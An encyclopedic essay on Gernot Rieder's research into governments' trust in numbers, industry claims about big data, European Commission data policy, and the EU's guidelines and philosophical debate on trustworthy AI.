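# Gernot Rieder on big data, trust in numbers and trustworthy AI in Europe

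## Gernot Rieder and his account of why governments trust numbers

Gernot Rieder is an Austrian-born researcher in the ethics of information technology and in science and technology studies, the field that examines how scientific knowledge and technologies develop and how they change the societies that use them. He mainly studies public authorities' faith in data. He has written most of his work with others, most often the philosopher Judith Simon.

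Rieder studied communication and then science and technology studies at the University of Vienna. From 2011 to 2016, Simon led a project there on epistemic trust, the role of trust in knowledge, with about €200,000 from the Austrian Science Fund. Most of what people know, down to basic facts about themselves, comes from believing others, though philosophers have tended to tie knowledge to evidence. What people learn from others increasingly reaches them through search engines, recommender systems and data analysis. The grant paid for the first year of Rieder's doctorate at the IT University of Copenhagen, which Simon supervised. Rieder submitted his thesis in July 2018. From 2014 to 2018 he was an assistant editor of *Big Data & Society*, which published the first paper of his thesis.

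He then became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Hamburg, where Simon had taken up a professorship. His author profile from those years, Internet Policy Review's *Gernot Rieder*, lists his interests as the political economy of welfare AI, the roots of trust in data and the history of computerisation. He later moved to Bergen to join a project on Covid-19 contact tracing as digital politics. In August 2026 the University of Bergen's staff page *Gernot Rieder* listed him as a guest researcher. He is easy to confuse with Bernhard Rieder of the University of Amsterdam. The same issue of *Internet Policy Review* carried *Towards platform observability* (2020), by Bernhard Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann, and *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020), by Simon, Pak-Hang Wong and Gernot Rieder.

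Rieder's thesis, *Big Data* (2018), consists of five papers and a framing essay. He wrote three of the papers with Simon, one with Thomas Völker of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and one alone. In the first, "Datatrust", he and Simon look for the historical roots of governments' faith in numbers. The other four deal with the promises of data vendors, the Commission's policy documents, technology assessment (advising governments on the likely consequences of new technologies), and fifteen novels, stories, films and television programmes about societies run on data.

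Its subtitle, *Or, the vision that would not fade*, sums up the argument. Rieder thought the term "big data" might fall out of use, as many people in the mid-2010s expected, but that the wish behind it for efficiency, predictability and control would last because it was much older. As a rough check, he counted the *New York Times* articles that used the term in the first three months of each year: 54 in 2014, 20 in 2016 and 33 in 2018. He noted that the debate had already begun to shift towards algorithms and artificial intelligence. He also reviewed the harms that other scholars had documented in surveillance, discrimination and the market power of large internet companies. He was worried about how people perceive, use and govern measurement, rather than about measurement itself.

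### What "Datatrust" sets out to explain

The usual technical definition of big data, from the analyst Doug Laney, is more data, arriving faster, in more varied forms. Rieder and Simon, in *Datatrust* (2016), found this too narrow. They use the term for very large digital datasets, the techniques for analysing them, and the widespread belief that these yield superior knowledge. They took the last part from the researchers danah boyd and Kate Crawford, and it is the part they want to explain. A large dataset can be a worse guide than a small one if the wrong people are in it, so the belief that more data means better insight must come from something other than logic.

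They look for that source in government, specifically in evidence-based policy, the practice of justifying public decisions with research findings and, increasingly, with data. British ministries had adopted the practice by the late 1990s, before big data. Big data renewed its appeal with the promise that officials could watch a policy's effects in real time or forecast them before acting.

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is the quality in the trusted party that warrants it. Either can exist without the other, since people sometimes trust swindlers and distrust honest accountants. "Datatrust" is about the attitude. Its title means trust in data, as the German version, *Vertrauen in Daten* (2018), shows. It does not refer to a data trust, which is a legal arrangement for managing data on other people's behalf.

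### From gentlemen to institutions to numbers

The argument starts from the historian Steven Shapin's view that trust keeps societies together and that science needs it as much as anything else does. People doubt particular claims within a system they otherwise trust. A chemist who doubts one result, for example, still takes for granted the purity of the reagents, the calibration of the balance and the honesty of many earlier reports. If Shapin is right, a historian can ask whom or what people believed in any period, and on what grounds.

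In the seventeenth-century England that Shapin studied, people believed gentlemen. They reasoned that a man with his own income and no patron to please had little reason to lie, so his word could settle whether an experiment had worked. Modern societies moved much of this trust to institutions. A reader believes a physicist she has never met less because of his character than because a university trained him, referees read his paper and colleagues would expose him if he cheated.

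The third form Rieder and Simon describe is trust in numbers, which they distinguish from counting itself because it involves deferring to the figures. The historian of statistics Alain Desrosières traces modern statistical work to the "political arithmetic" of seventeenth-century England, and French officials of the eighteenth century carried out surveys partly to unify their country into one territory with common measures. Such figures helped central governments tax people and manage trade at a distance, but the officials who used them did not defer to them. According to Theodore Porter, whose *Trust in Numbers* (1995) supplies most of the paper's history, administrative elites thought a measurement useful only once an expert had interpreted it. They reached agreement by talking, and they gave little weight to statistics from outsiders because a figure's credibility depended on the standing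 of the office behind it.

According to Porter, that order began to reverse in the first half of the twentieth century. Officials and professionals replaced discretion with fixed calculation, and their results became more credible the less they depended on the person who produced them. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity, meaning knowledge produced by fixed rules or machines, without personal judgement. Machines served the ideal and also came to symbolise it, because they have no interests and cannot be tempted, and so offered what Daston and Galison call "freedom from will".

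This sequence simplifies the history. Shapin's gentlemen and the first political arithmeticians lived in the same century. Rieder and Simon write that trust in numbers first accompanied and then superseded the older forms, but "superseded" seems too strong, because it is hard to believe an inflation figure while thinking that the statistical office falsifies its data. Numbers probably conceal the need for institutional trust more often than they remove it. This doesn't undermine their argument, though, because it only requires officials to have become more willing to hide behind figures, which could happen while people continued to trust institutions in other ways.

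### Why officials tie their own hands

Discretion gives officials power, so it is odd that they surrender it. Part of the explanation is technical. As calculating machines improved, accountants could mechanise more of their work, and many came to see human intervention as a source of error. Rieder and Simon put more weight on a political explanation, again from Porter, that officials turn to numbers when they are weak.

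An agency with secure standing can justify a decision by appealing to its own judgement. An agency that faces hostile auditors, rival politicians and a suspicious public cannot, because people will ask whose interests that judgement served. If it has followed a published rule, it can reply that anyone applying the same rule to the same figures would have reached the same result. The rule limits officials' discretion but protects them from criticism. Rieder and Simon describe this as a way of "making decisions without having to decide". Professions that outsiders can easily criticise likewise have more use for strict methods than those that can keep outsiders out.

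So they read a heavy reliance on numbers as a symptom of insecurity, which reverses a common picture of the number-loving bureaucrat as an overconfident technocrat. Porter's technocrats belonged to fairly secure elites and insisted that social problems called for cultivated judgement, while officials under pressure relied on formulas. This is the most original step in the argument as applied to big data. It also makes the argument testable, at least in principle, since secure authorities should quantify less eagerly than contested ones.

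### What big data adds to mechanical objectivity

Rieder and Simon claim that big data extends the old ideal in four ways. They treat all four as promises and leave it to others to show how far the technology fulfils them. As an invented example, suppose a city has too few food inspectors to visit every restaurant. For years, a senior inspector chose which ones to visit, based on experience. After a scandal about favouritism, the city adopted a points system based on past violations, which is the twentieth-century form of mechanical objectivity.

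First, big data extends automation. Under the points system, people still gathered the records, filed them and added up the scores. Software can now collect, store and analyse the data, so people handle less of the process.

It is also supposed to reduce the need for theory and expertise. Someone had to decide that past violations matter, presumably from some idea of why kitchens become dirty. A program that searches for correlations could, for example, use a pattern of late deliveries to predict which restaurants will fail inspections, even if no one can explain the connection. There is a separate literature on the claim that data can replace theory in this way, and Rieder and Simon took up the claim in a later paper.

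Officials can also measure more things, because phones, social media and networked sensors record movements and behaviour that no office could have tracked before. The city might read customers' online complaints, or the temperature of every refrigerator. Finally, a predictive model estimates how a restaurant will behave, rather than describing how it has behaved as the points system did, and the city acts on the estimate before anyone has fallen ill.

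The list explains persuasively what attracts an insecure official, but its second item creates a difficulty that Rieder and Simon pass over quickly. The points system protected the city because the restaurant owner could read it and check the sum. Rieder and Simon remark that modern analytical software is often thoroughly opaque, and they count this opacity towards its air of impersonality. Yet an official who cannot explain why the model selected one restaurant over another has lost the defence that Porter's officials gained by following explicit criteria. Big data can offer the impersonality of the older rules without their openness to checking. The historical argument does not settle whether officials value the look of neutrality more than a defence that would hold up under questioning, or whether opaque systems will serve them badly once someone challenges a decision in court.

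### The European Commission as the example

The paper's one contemporary case is the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. Citizens and national governments alike contest its authority, and Rieder and Simon observe that it has become one of the keenest quantifiers in politics. They say this is no coincidence. Officials there, on their reading, use impartial-looking numbers to shield themselves from public and judicial scrutiny. (The Commission does not seem to have held this against them. In June 2026 it appointed Simon to its scientific panel on the AI Act, the Union's law on artificial intelligence, according to the University of Hamburg's *Prof. Dr. Judith Simon*.)

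The example takes up only a sentence or two of a six-page commentary. It shows a contested authority that likes numbers. To show that the authority likes numbers because people contest it, one would want to compare it with a similar body that has a secure position and less interest in data, or to compare the same body before and after it lost public confidence.

Rieder came closer to the second comparison in his thesis, with figures from the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. In spring 2007, before the financial crisis, 57 percent of respondents tended to trust the Union. By autumn 2016, 36 percent did and 54 percent tended not to. The Commission documents on big data that he collected date from 2012 to early 2017, so the enthusiasm coincided with a period of low trust. This timing fits the explanation but gives little reason to prefer it to others, because the technology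 also became cheap in those years and businesses were widely discussing it. The survey also measured trust in the Union, not in the Commission alone.

### Growth, efficiency and control as rival explanations

The most obvious rival to the distrust explanation is money. Near the start of their paper, Rieder and Simon quote the Commission describing big data as "oil", "gold" and a "key asset", all terms people use for wealth. American and European officials also expected more efficient government and better public services. Only some of the quoted hopes, such as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's wish for regulation to be empirically justified in advance, sound like an authority preparing its defence. The distrust explanation could still be right, since officials are unlikely to announce that they use numbers to protect themselves from criticism. But Rieder and Simon infer that motive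 from the situation, while the economic motive is on the record.

By 2018 Rieder had widened the explanation. In the paper he wrote alone, on the Commission's documents, he names the search for growth after the financial crisis first, then the loss of legitimacy, and then what the sociologist Helga Nowotny calls a craving for certainty. This third cause differs from distrust, because even a ministry that everyone trusted would still want forecasts. A forecast turns an open-ended uncertainty into a risk with a number attached, and officials find it easier to act on a number. Rieder also partly accepts the older view of the Commission as a technocratic body that always needs expertise and information. This account is more believable than the one in "Datatrust" but less distinctive. It is also hard to say how much each cause contributes, since they all push in the same direction.

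Another rival explanation is historical. The sociologist David Beer, in *How should we do the history of big data?* (2016), draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who described an "avalanche of numbers" between about 1820 and 1840. Hacking attributed it at least partly to industrialisation and to people moving from the countryside into towns. States had more people to keep track of in crowded places, and they counted and classified them. This explanation does not require officials to have felt insecure, and the avalanche came well before the twentieth-century pressures that Porter describes.

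In "Datatrust", Rieder and Simon mention that Chile's socialist government under Salvador Allende built a computerised system for managing the economy, and that Augusto Pinochet's regime ran a data bank called Condor. They use the two cases to show that data-driven control can appeal to opposite ends of politics. Pinochet's case is also a counterexample of sorts to the idea that governments want numbers to satisfy auditors or voters. As a dictator he had to satisfy neither, but his regime still wanted data for control, as early modern states did.

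Most of these rival explanations are compatible with Rieder and Simon's account because they explain different things. Industrialisation and the wish for control explain why states gather so much information, and the pursuit of growth explains why a government would subsidise a data industry. None of them explains very well why an official who is entitled to use judgement would rather point to a figure. The argument from weakness is strong here, because an insecure government has a reason to make its decisions look impersonal that a government pursuing growth does not particularly have. It should care most about this when somebody is likely to object, as with the impact assessment for a disputed law or a decision that may end up before a judge. Someone could test the account by comparing how officials justify contested decisions with how they justify uncontested ones.

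On this reading, distrust is a cause of one specific habit, and Rieder and Simon overreach when they say that the big data phenomenon as a whole flourishes because democracies are distrustful. Beer also suggests that the concept of big data may have spread further than the data, since few people have the access or skill to analyse very large datasets but anyone can use the phrase. Some of the enthusiasm may have been only officials using a fashionable term that vendors had worked hard to promote.

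### When people distrust the numbers as well

The account assumes that numbers have enough authority to protect governments that rely on them from criticism. In early 2017 the political economist William Davies cast doubt on this by arguing that statistics were losing their authority with the public. John Pullinger, then the United Kingdom's National Statistician, disagreed in a letter to the *Guardian*, later published in French as *La statistique est encore plus importante dans un monde de « post-vérité »* (2017). He replied that the age of statistics was not over and that statisticians could now help society make better decisions by providing the best figures.

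Davies and Pullinger were partly addressing different problems, since Davies was concerned with trust and Pullinger's remedy bears on trustworthiness. A statistical office can improve its figures every year and still lose the public's trust if people cannot see the improvement or think the office serves somebody else.

If Davies was right, officials who answer distrust with statistics are giving people something else to distrust. Rieder and Simon's account can partly withstand this objection, because it explains why officials use numbers, and officials may favour a strategy that doesn't work. Judges, auditors and national governments may also accept a calculation that doesn't persuade voters, and an agency might value their acceptance by itself. When people stop believing the statistical office, officials may even look for data that seem less shaped by people, such as big data. But if rising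 trust shows that the numbers work and falling trust shows why officials need more of them, no survey result could count against the explanation.

The account still needs evidence about the public. Rieder and Simon say that people expect numbers to offer fairness where trust is missing, and they support this with Porter's history. But they report no survey or experiment on whether people accept a decision more readily when a model makes it. A fairly simple study could test this by giving two groups the same unwelcome decision, telling one that an official weighed the case and the other that a program scored it, and asking each how far they accept the outcome and trust the agency. If the program made no difference, or lowered acceptance or trust, officials would be giving up their discretion for something that protects them, at best, only from auditors and courts.

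## Big data as a new empiricism, in industry claims and European policy

"Datatrust" explains why officials might want to defer to figures, but says little about why anyone thinks the figures deserve that deference. In the second paper of the thesis, *Big Data: A New Empiricism and Its Epistemic and Socio-Political Consequences* (2017), Rieder and Simon examine what kind of knowledge companies promise when they sell data analysis. In news reports, product pages, technical reports and popular books, they found four recurring promises: that big data covers everyone, needs no theory, has no bias and makes the future predictable.

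The name "new empiricism" comes from the geographer Rob Kitchin. Empiricists hold that knowledge comes from observation. The new version adds that, with enough data and the right techniques, analysts can find what matters without a theory to guide their search. Kitchin thought the idea served largely as sales talk. Rieder and Simon took it seriously because they thought people who misjudge what data can show will also misjudge the ethics and politics of using them. In *The dual sociality of big data practices*, Simon gives the example of privacy, where nobody can assess a promise of anonymity without knowing how easily an analyst could re-identify the people in the data.

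Rieder later explained that their main aim was to show that the four claims feed a culture in which people treat numbers as beyond challenge, rather than to prove the claims false. The paper covers the objections in one paragraph, mostly by citing other scholars, so the arguments need fuller explanation.

### The four claims

Enthusiasts write the first claim as "N = all", meaning the sample is the whole population. A polling firm asks a thousand people and estimates what everyone else thinks. A company that logs every purchase doesn't need to estimate, and it sees what people do rather than what they say they do. The claim is sometimes true, since a bank does hold all of its own transactions. But those records cover only the bank's customers, so a city that uses them to study its residents will miss everyone without an account. Adding more customers doesn't fix this, because it reduces only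 random sampling error.

Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, made the second claim most boldly. In *The End of Theory*, Anderson (2008) argued that the scientific routine of forming a hypothesis, building a model and testing it was becoming obsolete. Google ranked web pages by counting the links to them, without explaining why one page was better than another, and he thought science could work the same way. His best example was the biologist J. Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and air and found thousands of previously unknown species without learning what any of them looked like.

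Venter's work is an awkward example, because a stretch of DNA is evidence of a new species only to someone who already believes that species differ in their DNA and has a database of known ones for comparison. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a more general version of this objection about machine learning. It calls the hope that data will speak for themselves the "Theory-Free Ideal", and points out that no program can learn without either outside supervision or built-in assumptions. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so a program that predicts the next point must be built to favor some curves over others, for example smooth ones. But this is a thin sort of theory, and Anderson could accept it and still say that scientists no longer need specific hypotheses about flu or proteins. That weaker claim is more interesting,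 and it may be true in some fields but not others.

The third claim is that data are neutral. One advocate quoted in the paper wrote that "it's humans, not algorithms, that have a bias problem". The claim is most plausible when programs are compared with people. A recruiter may mark down an applicant for having a foreign name, while a program can ignore names and apply the same rule to everyone. But the program learns its rule from records that people made. If managers promoted few women in the past, a program that looks for applicants who resemble the people they promoted may learn to prefer men consistently. Rieder and Simon rely on Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who argued that data mining can disadvantage whole classes of people even when the analysts do everything correctly.

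Finally, vendors promised certainty about the future. One software company offered "certainty in an uncertain world", and an advertising firm trademarked the slogan "Know ahead. Act before." The objection to such promises is that forecasts give probabilities. Someone who makes many forecasts at 70 percent should expect to be wrong about three times in ten. Hardly any statistician would deny this, so the objection applies more to the advertising than to the forecasting itself.

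The paper is weakened by how Rieder and Simon assemble the four claims: they use short quotations from vendors, journalists, lobbyists and academics without explaining how they chose them. They quote a book by the forecaster Nate Silver for the idea that law-like principles govern social life, then cite the same book against the idea that anyone can predict with certainty. It would be hard to find one person who holds all four claims in full. The claims are a better guide to what a buyer was likely to hear than to what data scientists believed.

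### Google Flu Trends as a test case

Rieder and Simon mention Google Flu Trends only in passing, but it bears on all four claims and its errors are well documented. Google launched the service in 2008 to estimate flu levels from people's Google searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already reported what share of doctor's visits were for flu-like illness, but it published each week's figure six days after the week ended and then kept revising it.

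According to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, Google tested 50 million common searches against the CDC's past figures and kept the 45 that matched best. A linear model then estimated doctor's visits from the frequency of those searches. Early reports put its accuracy at 97 percent.

Choosing from so many candidates is risky because some will match by chance. If none of the 50 million searches had anything to do with flu, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of matching the CDC's figures, about 50 would still match, which is more than the model used. The real searches did carry information about flu, but some were about high-school basketball and matched only because the basketball season falls in winter. Google's developers had to discard these, and could do so only because they already knew something about flu.

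In the winter of 2012/13, the model's estimates were far off. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, compared its weekly estimates with the CDC's final figures for the whole country and for ten regions. The mean squared error (the average of the squared differences) that season was 5.847 for Flu Trends and 0.175 for the CDC's own first estimates. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 2.4 and 0.4 percentage points. Flu-like illness usually accounts for only a few percent of doctor's visits, so an error of 2.4 points is very large. News coverage had probably led healthy people to search for flu, and the model could not distinguish flu from illnesses with similar symptoms. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

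Kandula and Shaman went further than critics often do and combined the Flu Trends estimates with official figures from the preceding weeks. This cut the mean squared error by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in 2012/13. Adding the corrected estimates to the CDC's early figures also improved forecasts for the following weeks in all but two regions. In *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (2015), Lampos, Miller and colleagues, some of them from Google's own Flu Trends team, similarly improved the model by adding what they call prior knowledge about the disease.

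The searches were useful, but not on their own. The claim that N = all was false because the data covered people who searched rather than people who were ill, and nobody could interpret the figures reliably without knowing why people search. But the developers had proposed Flu Trends as a supplement to official surveillance, so its failure mainly undermines the claims other people made about it.

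### What blind trust leads to

Rieder and Simon worry more about systems that nobody questions than about systems that fail. They think famous scandals can mislead people by making routine practices look exceptional. In 2014, for example, people were outraged when researchers reported that they had altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 Facebook users to study their emotions, even though Facebook adjusts news feeds all the time.

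They describe three consequences of blind trust, borrowing the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's phrase "black box society". The first is opacity. Companies and governments keep their systems secret, partly to stop people from gaming them. Even without secrecy, a learning system can be too complex for its own programmers to follow. The code also keeps changing. Google was altering its search algorithm 500 to 600 times a year, so an outsider's understanding of it might be out of date within months.

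Accountability is also weak. Companies apologised after a public outcry and carried on, and fines were small compared with their revenue. Existing privacy law depended on informed consent and on a clear line between personal and non-personal data, and big data undermined both.

Responsibility is also hard to assign when many people build a system and it goes on learning after they release it, a problem that philosophers call the responsibility gap. Google's autocomplete sometimes suggested defamatory phrases next to people's names. The company answered that an algorithm had produced them from other people's searches, without human involvement. Courts disagreed about whether that was a defence. Some imposed fines or ordered Google to remove suggestions, while an Italian court found it not liable.

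Rieder and Simon connect these problems to the four claims, arguing that each claim discourages a question. Someone who thinks the data cover everyone will not ask who is missing, and someone who thinks the data are neutral will see no reason to inspect them. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that the rhetoric persuaded the public, and companies would have kept their code secret in any case. Rieder and Simon also cite a 2014 Pew survey in which 91 percent of American adults agreed that consumers had lost control over how companies collect and use their personal information. These respondents don't sound blindly trusting. They may have put up with the systems because they saw no way to avoid them, in which case correcting their beliefs about data would not help much.

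### The European Commission's vision of big data

Rieder examined officials, a different audience, in the third paper of the thesis, *Tracing Big Data Imaginaries through Public Policy* (2018). He uses Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared vision of a desirable future to be reached through science and technology. Countries with access to the same technology can have very different visions of it. For example, nuclear power became part of French national identity, while rejecting it became part of Austria's. These visions matter because governments fund them, and a future first described as possible can become one that everyone is expected to help build.

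Rieder searched the Commission's website for documents that mention big data and collected about 120, including speeches, policy communications, news items and blog posts. He analysed them using grounded theory, a method in which the researcher labels passages with codes drawn from the texts, groups the codes into themes, and tests the themes on further texts. Although this method starts from the data, Rieder also brought Jasanoff and Kim's concept to his reading, which somewhat supports his view that nobody reads without some idea of what to look for.

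He found three narratives, the most prominent of which was about economic growth. The documents forecast that the market for big data technology and services would grow by 40 percent a year and that big data would add 1.9 percent to the Union's economic growth by 2020. Neelie Kroes, the commissioner for digital policy until 2014, warned that Europe could "either be at the table – or on the menu". In the second narrative, big data would make public services better and cheaper, for example through linked health systems and smoother traffic, provided that public bodies opened up their data for businesses to reuse. In the third, it would provide evidence for policy, as officials could simulate measures before adopting them and forecast anything from crop yields to the state of the economy.

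Risks were a minor topic in the documents, which mostly reduced them to privacy and security and treated both as problems that better technology could fix.

Rieder's most important argument is that the European Commission should have worked on making services trustworthy and let trust follow. Andrus Ansip, a vice-president of the Commission, had said that a digital market based on data would not work without people's trust, and the Commission set out to increase that trust. Rieder objects that a publicity campaign or an impressive certificate can make people trust a service that doesn't deserve it. The distinction between trust and trustworthiness also matters for the Commission's 2019 guidelines on artificial intelligence.

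Rieder shows that when the Commission talked about big data, it sought to make technology trusted more than to make it trustworthy, but this may not be true of the Commission in general. He himself calls the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which strengthened people's rights over their data and raised the fines for violations, an important step towards trustworthy systems. The GDPR came from the same Commission, but its text never refers to big data, and Rieder concludes that the enthusiasm for big data and the regulation developed separately. However, he selected his documents by the phrase "big data". If officials used that phrase when promoting technology and other words when regulating it, his collection would look one-sided however well the Commission balanced the two.

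Documents also record what officials said in public, which may differ from what they believed. Rieder interviewed nobody for the study, doesn't report how many documents contained each narrative, and takes many of his most striking quotations from Kroes's speeches. He calls the picture "decidedly partial". The Commission did announce a €2.5 billion partnership with the data industry in 2014, but showing that the vision influenced this spending would take interviews or internal papers.

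### Epistemic vigilance

If the aim is trustworthiness, someone has to be able to tell which systems are trustworthy. Rieder and Simon call for epistemic vigilance, a term from the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues for the habit and the means of checking whether a source of information deserves belief. In their view, people now trust by default and find out about problems later. They want whoever runs a system to show first that it is trustworthy, and others to have the access and skill to check. In the invented example, the city that predicts which restaurants will fail inspections would have to publish the data it uses and its record of correct predictions before sending out any inspectors.

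They combine four kinds of measure:

- hard law, such as the GDPR
- soft law, such as voluntary codes of conduct
- software design, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that analysts can study a group while learning little about any one member
- education for researchers, policymakers, journalists and the public

The list is sensible but thin, as they don't work out who would check what, or what should happen if a system fails the check. If, as they argue, programmers can't follow a complex learning system, giving outsiders access to the code will not be enough. The right to test the system matters more for this kind of vigilance than the right to read its code, because outsiders can learn a lot from tests such as submitting pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

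The role of ordinary citizens is harder to defend. In his study of the Commission, Rieder criticises officials for expecting people to guard their own data, when hardly anyone reads privacy policies and many Europeans have few digital skills. The same objection applies to vigilance if it means every citizen should check every algorithm. Vigilance is more realistic if auditors, regulators and journalists do most of the checking, but then citizens have to trust the checkers, so it still depends on trust in institutions.

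### Which objections survive better AI

When Rieder and Simon wrote, critics could point to crude models like Flu Trends. Prediction has since improved greatly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, as the most prominent example. A public database now holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 2 makes these predictions without the kind of explicit theory that scientists traditionally wanted, so it comes closer to vindicating Anderson than anything available in 2008.

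AlphaFold doesn't fully vindicate him, because its developers trained it on structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, and built in knowledge of geometry and evolution. In physics, according to *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), developers write known equations into the training objective, which penalises the model for breaking them. Proteins are also an unusually favourable subject because news coverage doesn't affect how they fold, whereas it does affect how people search. Still, a critic can no longer assume that a model without an explicit theory will predict badly.

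The objection that prediction is not the same as understanding has held up better. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, raise it about brain science, where large AI models predict well but researchers still have to connect the models' computations to mechanisms in the brain. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) raises the practical worry that scientists who can't follow a theory may not know when it breaks down, and may need AI to explain the theory as well as produce it. An official who used one AI system to check another would be in a similar position, and would need some reason to trust the system doing the checking.

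For policy, the most useful evidence comes from the social sciences. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) recounts that AI predicted some kinds of behaviour better than experts' theories did, and that some people expected theory to end. Instead, economics and parts of other fields were transformed by causal inference methods, which estimate what would happen if somebody intervened. A prediction is enough for a city that only wants to know where to send its food inspectors. But to find out whether free hygiene training would make kitchens cleaner, the city needs to know about causes, which it can't learn from a more accurate forecast of which kitchens are dirty.

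The objection about neutrality applies even when a model predicts well. Suppose that people in two districts commit crimes at the same rate, but police patrol one district twice as heavily and make twice as many arrests there. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate residents of the more heavily patrolled district as twice as risky. A less accurate model might happen to treat them more fairly. The error comes from using arrests to measure crime, so predicting arrests more accurately doesn't correct it.

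Accountability is needed even when predictions are accurate, and better systems could make it harder to secure, since officials have less reason to check a model that is nearly always right. If a model is right 99 times in 100, the person it gets wrong still needs an explanation and someone with the authority to reverse the decision.

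## The critique of the European Union's idea of trustworthy AI

Rieder had criticised the Commission for trying to raise people's trust in data services instead of making the services trustworthy. In June 2018, a month before he submitted his thesis, the Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, which made trustworthiness its central idea. Rieder, Simon and Wong examined the group's idea of trustworthy AI in a book chapter. By then, other philosophers were arguing over whether a machine can be trustworthy, and a member of the expert group had accused companies of using ethics to delay regulation.

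### The expert group's guidelines

The group had 52 members. It published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. Robust means that it works dependably and takes account of its social surroundings. The guidelines deal only with ethics and robustness and leave lawfulness to legislation.

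The ethical component rests on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means people can find out how and why a system reached its result. The group accepted that these principles can conflict and offered no fixed rule for settling such conflicts.

Seven requirements translate the principles into practice. Suppose a hospital buys a program that looks for tumours in scans. The requirements would then mean roughly the following:

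- **Human agency and oversight:** doctors understand the program well enough to overrule it.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the program is accurate, gives reproducible results, and has a fallback if it fails.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the hospital protects patients' scans and controls their quality and who can see them.
- **Transparency:** staff can trace how the program reached a result, and patients know that the hospital uses AI.
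- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the program works for all groups of patients, including disabled people.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** developers consider the program's effects on society, the environment and future generations.
- **Accountability:** auditors can examine the program, and patients it harms can obtain redress.

The guidelines were voluntary. After a trial that ended in December 2019, the group published the requirements as a self-assessment checklist in July 2020. The hospital could fill it in, but no one would check the answers. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that stakeholders had generally welcomed the practical guidance.

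Most of the requirements are demands on people. A program can't arrange its own audit or compensate a patient, so "trustworthy AI" partly refers to trustworthy developers and hospitals. But the group wanted "trustworthy" to describe the technology as well, and much of the philosophical dispute is about whether it should.

### "Mapping the Stony Road toward Trustworthy AI"

Rieder, Simon and Wong (2021), in *Mapping the Stony Road toward Trustworthy AI*, describe the idea of trustworthy AI as a response to public criticism of AI, which was spreading into sensitive areas of life without proper checks. They note that some people saw the guidelines as an important step towards governing AI, while others saw them as a distraction from real regulation. The chapter dates from 2020, before the Commission proposed a law on AI, so both views were still reasonable guesses.

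They examine whether the concept makes sense and whether anyone could put it into practice. After summarising the guidelines and their vision, they review what philosophers have meant by trust and trustworthiness. They then discuss the obstacles to knowing whether an AI system deserves trust, and the moral requirements on those who try to build trustworthy AI. Rieder and Simon had already described two such obstacles, secrecy and complexity, in their paper on the new empiricism.

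The chapter ends by arguing for a "trustworthy AI culture" that respects and protects foundational values. It keeps the concept of trustworthy AI but doesn't treat the guidelines as enough to realise it. The word "culture" shifts attention from the single system to the people and institutions around it, which fits Rieder's earlier view that trust should follow from how well those people do their work. But a culture is hard to inspect. An auditor can check whether the hospital keeps a record of the program's errors much more easily than whether the staff care about them.

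### The argument that AI can only be relied on

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and a member of the expert group, attacked the concept of trustworthy AI in the week the guidelines came out. In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called it "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He added that robust AI would only make an untrustworthy company more effective at behaving unethically.

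*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives the fullest version of the argument. A patient who trusts a surgeon is confident that she will operate well, believes she is competent, and is vulnerable if she fails. The same could be true of his attitude to a scanner. But he may feel betrayed if the surgeon is careless, whereas a broken scanner can only disappoint him. Many philosophers therefore treat trust as reliance plus an "extra factor" (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), but disagree about what that factor is.

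Ryan's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trust requires that the trusted party act out of goodwill towards the person who trusts, or out of a commitment for which others can hold it responsible.
2. AI has no goodwill, because it feels nothing and its decisions don't matter to it.
3. AI has no such commitment, because it isn't a moral agent that anyone could properly blame.
4. So people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and AI cannot be trustworthy.

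The argument depends mainly on its first premise. Someone could reject it and hold that trusting somebody is just predicting, from past behaviour, that they will do what you expect. AI easily qualifies for trust in that sense. Ryan answers with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, about a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears legal sanctions. His staff can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but they would be wrong to call him trustworthy. Ryan also points out that people sometimes make peace treaties with those who have broken earlier agreements, so trust can go beyond what past behaviour supports.

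The employer example is convincing about people, but it less clearly applies to machines. The employer's bad motive disqualifies him, while the tumour program has no motive, and someone could argue that motives matter only in things that have them.

The second premise seems true of the tumour program. Ryan restricted the argument to narrow AI, built for specific tasks, and described any show of emotion by a machine as a pre-defined, programmed response. That description does not fit today's language models well, because they learned to express concern from text and nobody wrote their responses in advance. The premise could still be true of them, but it would need a different argument.

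On the third premise, Ryan rejects the conclusion some philosophers draw from the responsibility gap, that nobody can fairly answer for what a learning system does. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its AI, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to excuse itself by pointing to the car's autonomy, and calling the AI trustworthy makes such excuses easier. This part of the argument matters most for policy, and it doesn't depend on any particular theory of trust, since someone who calls machines trustworthy can still want the manufacturer held liable.

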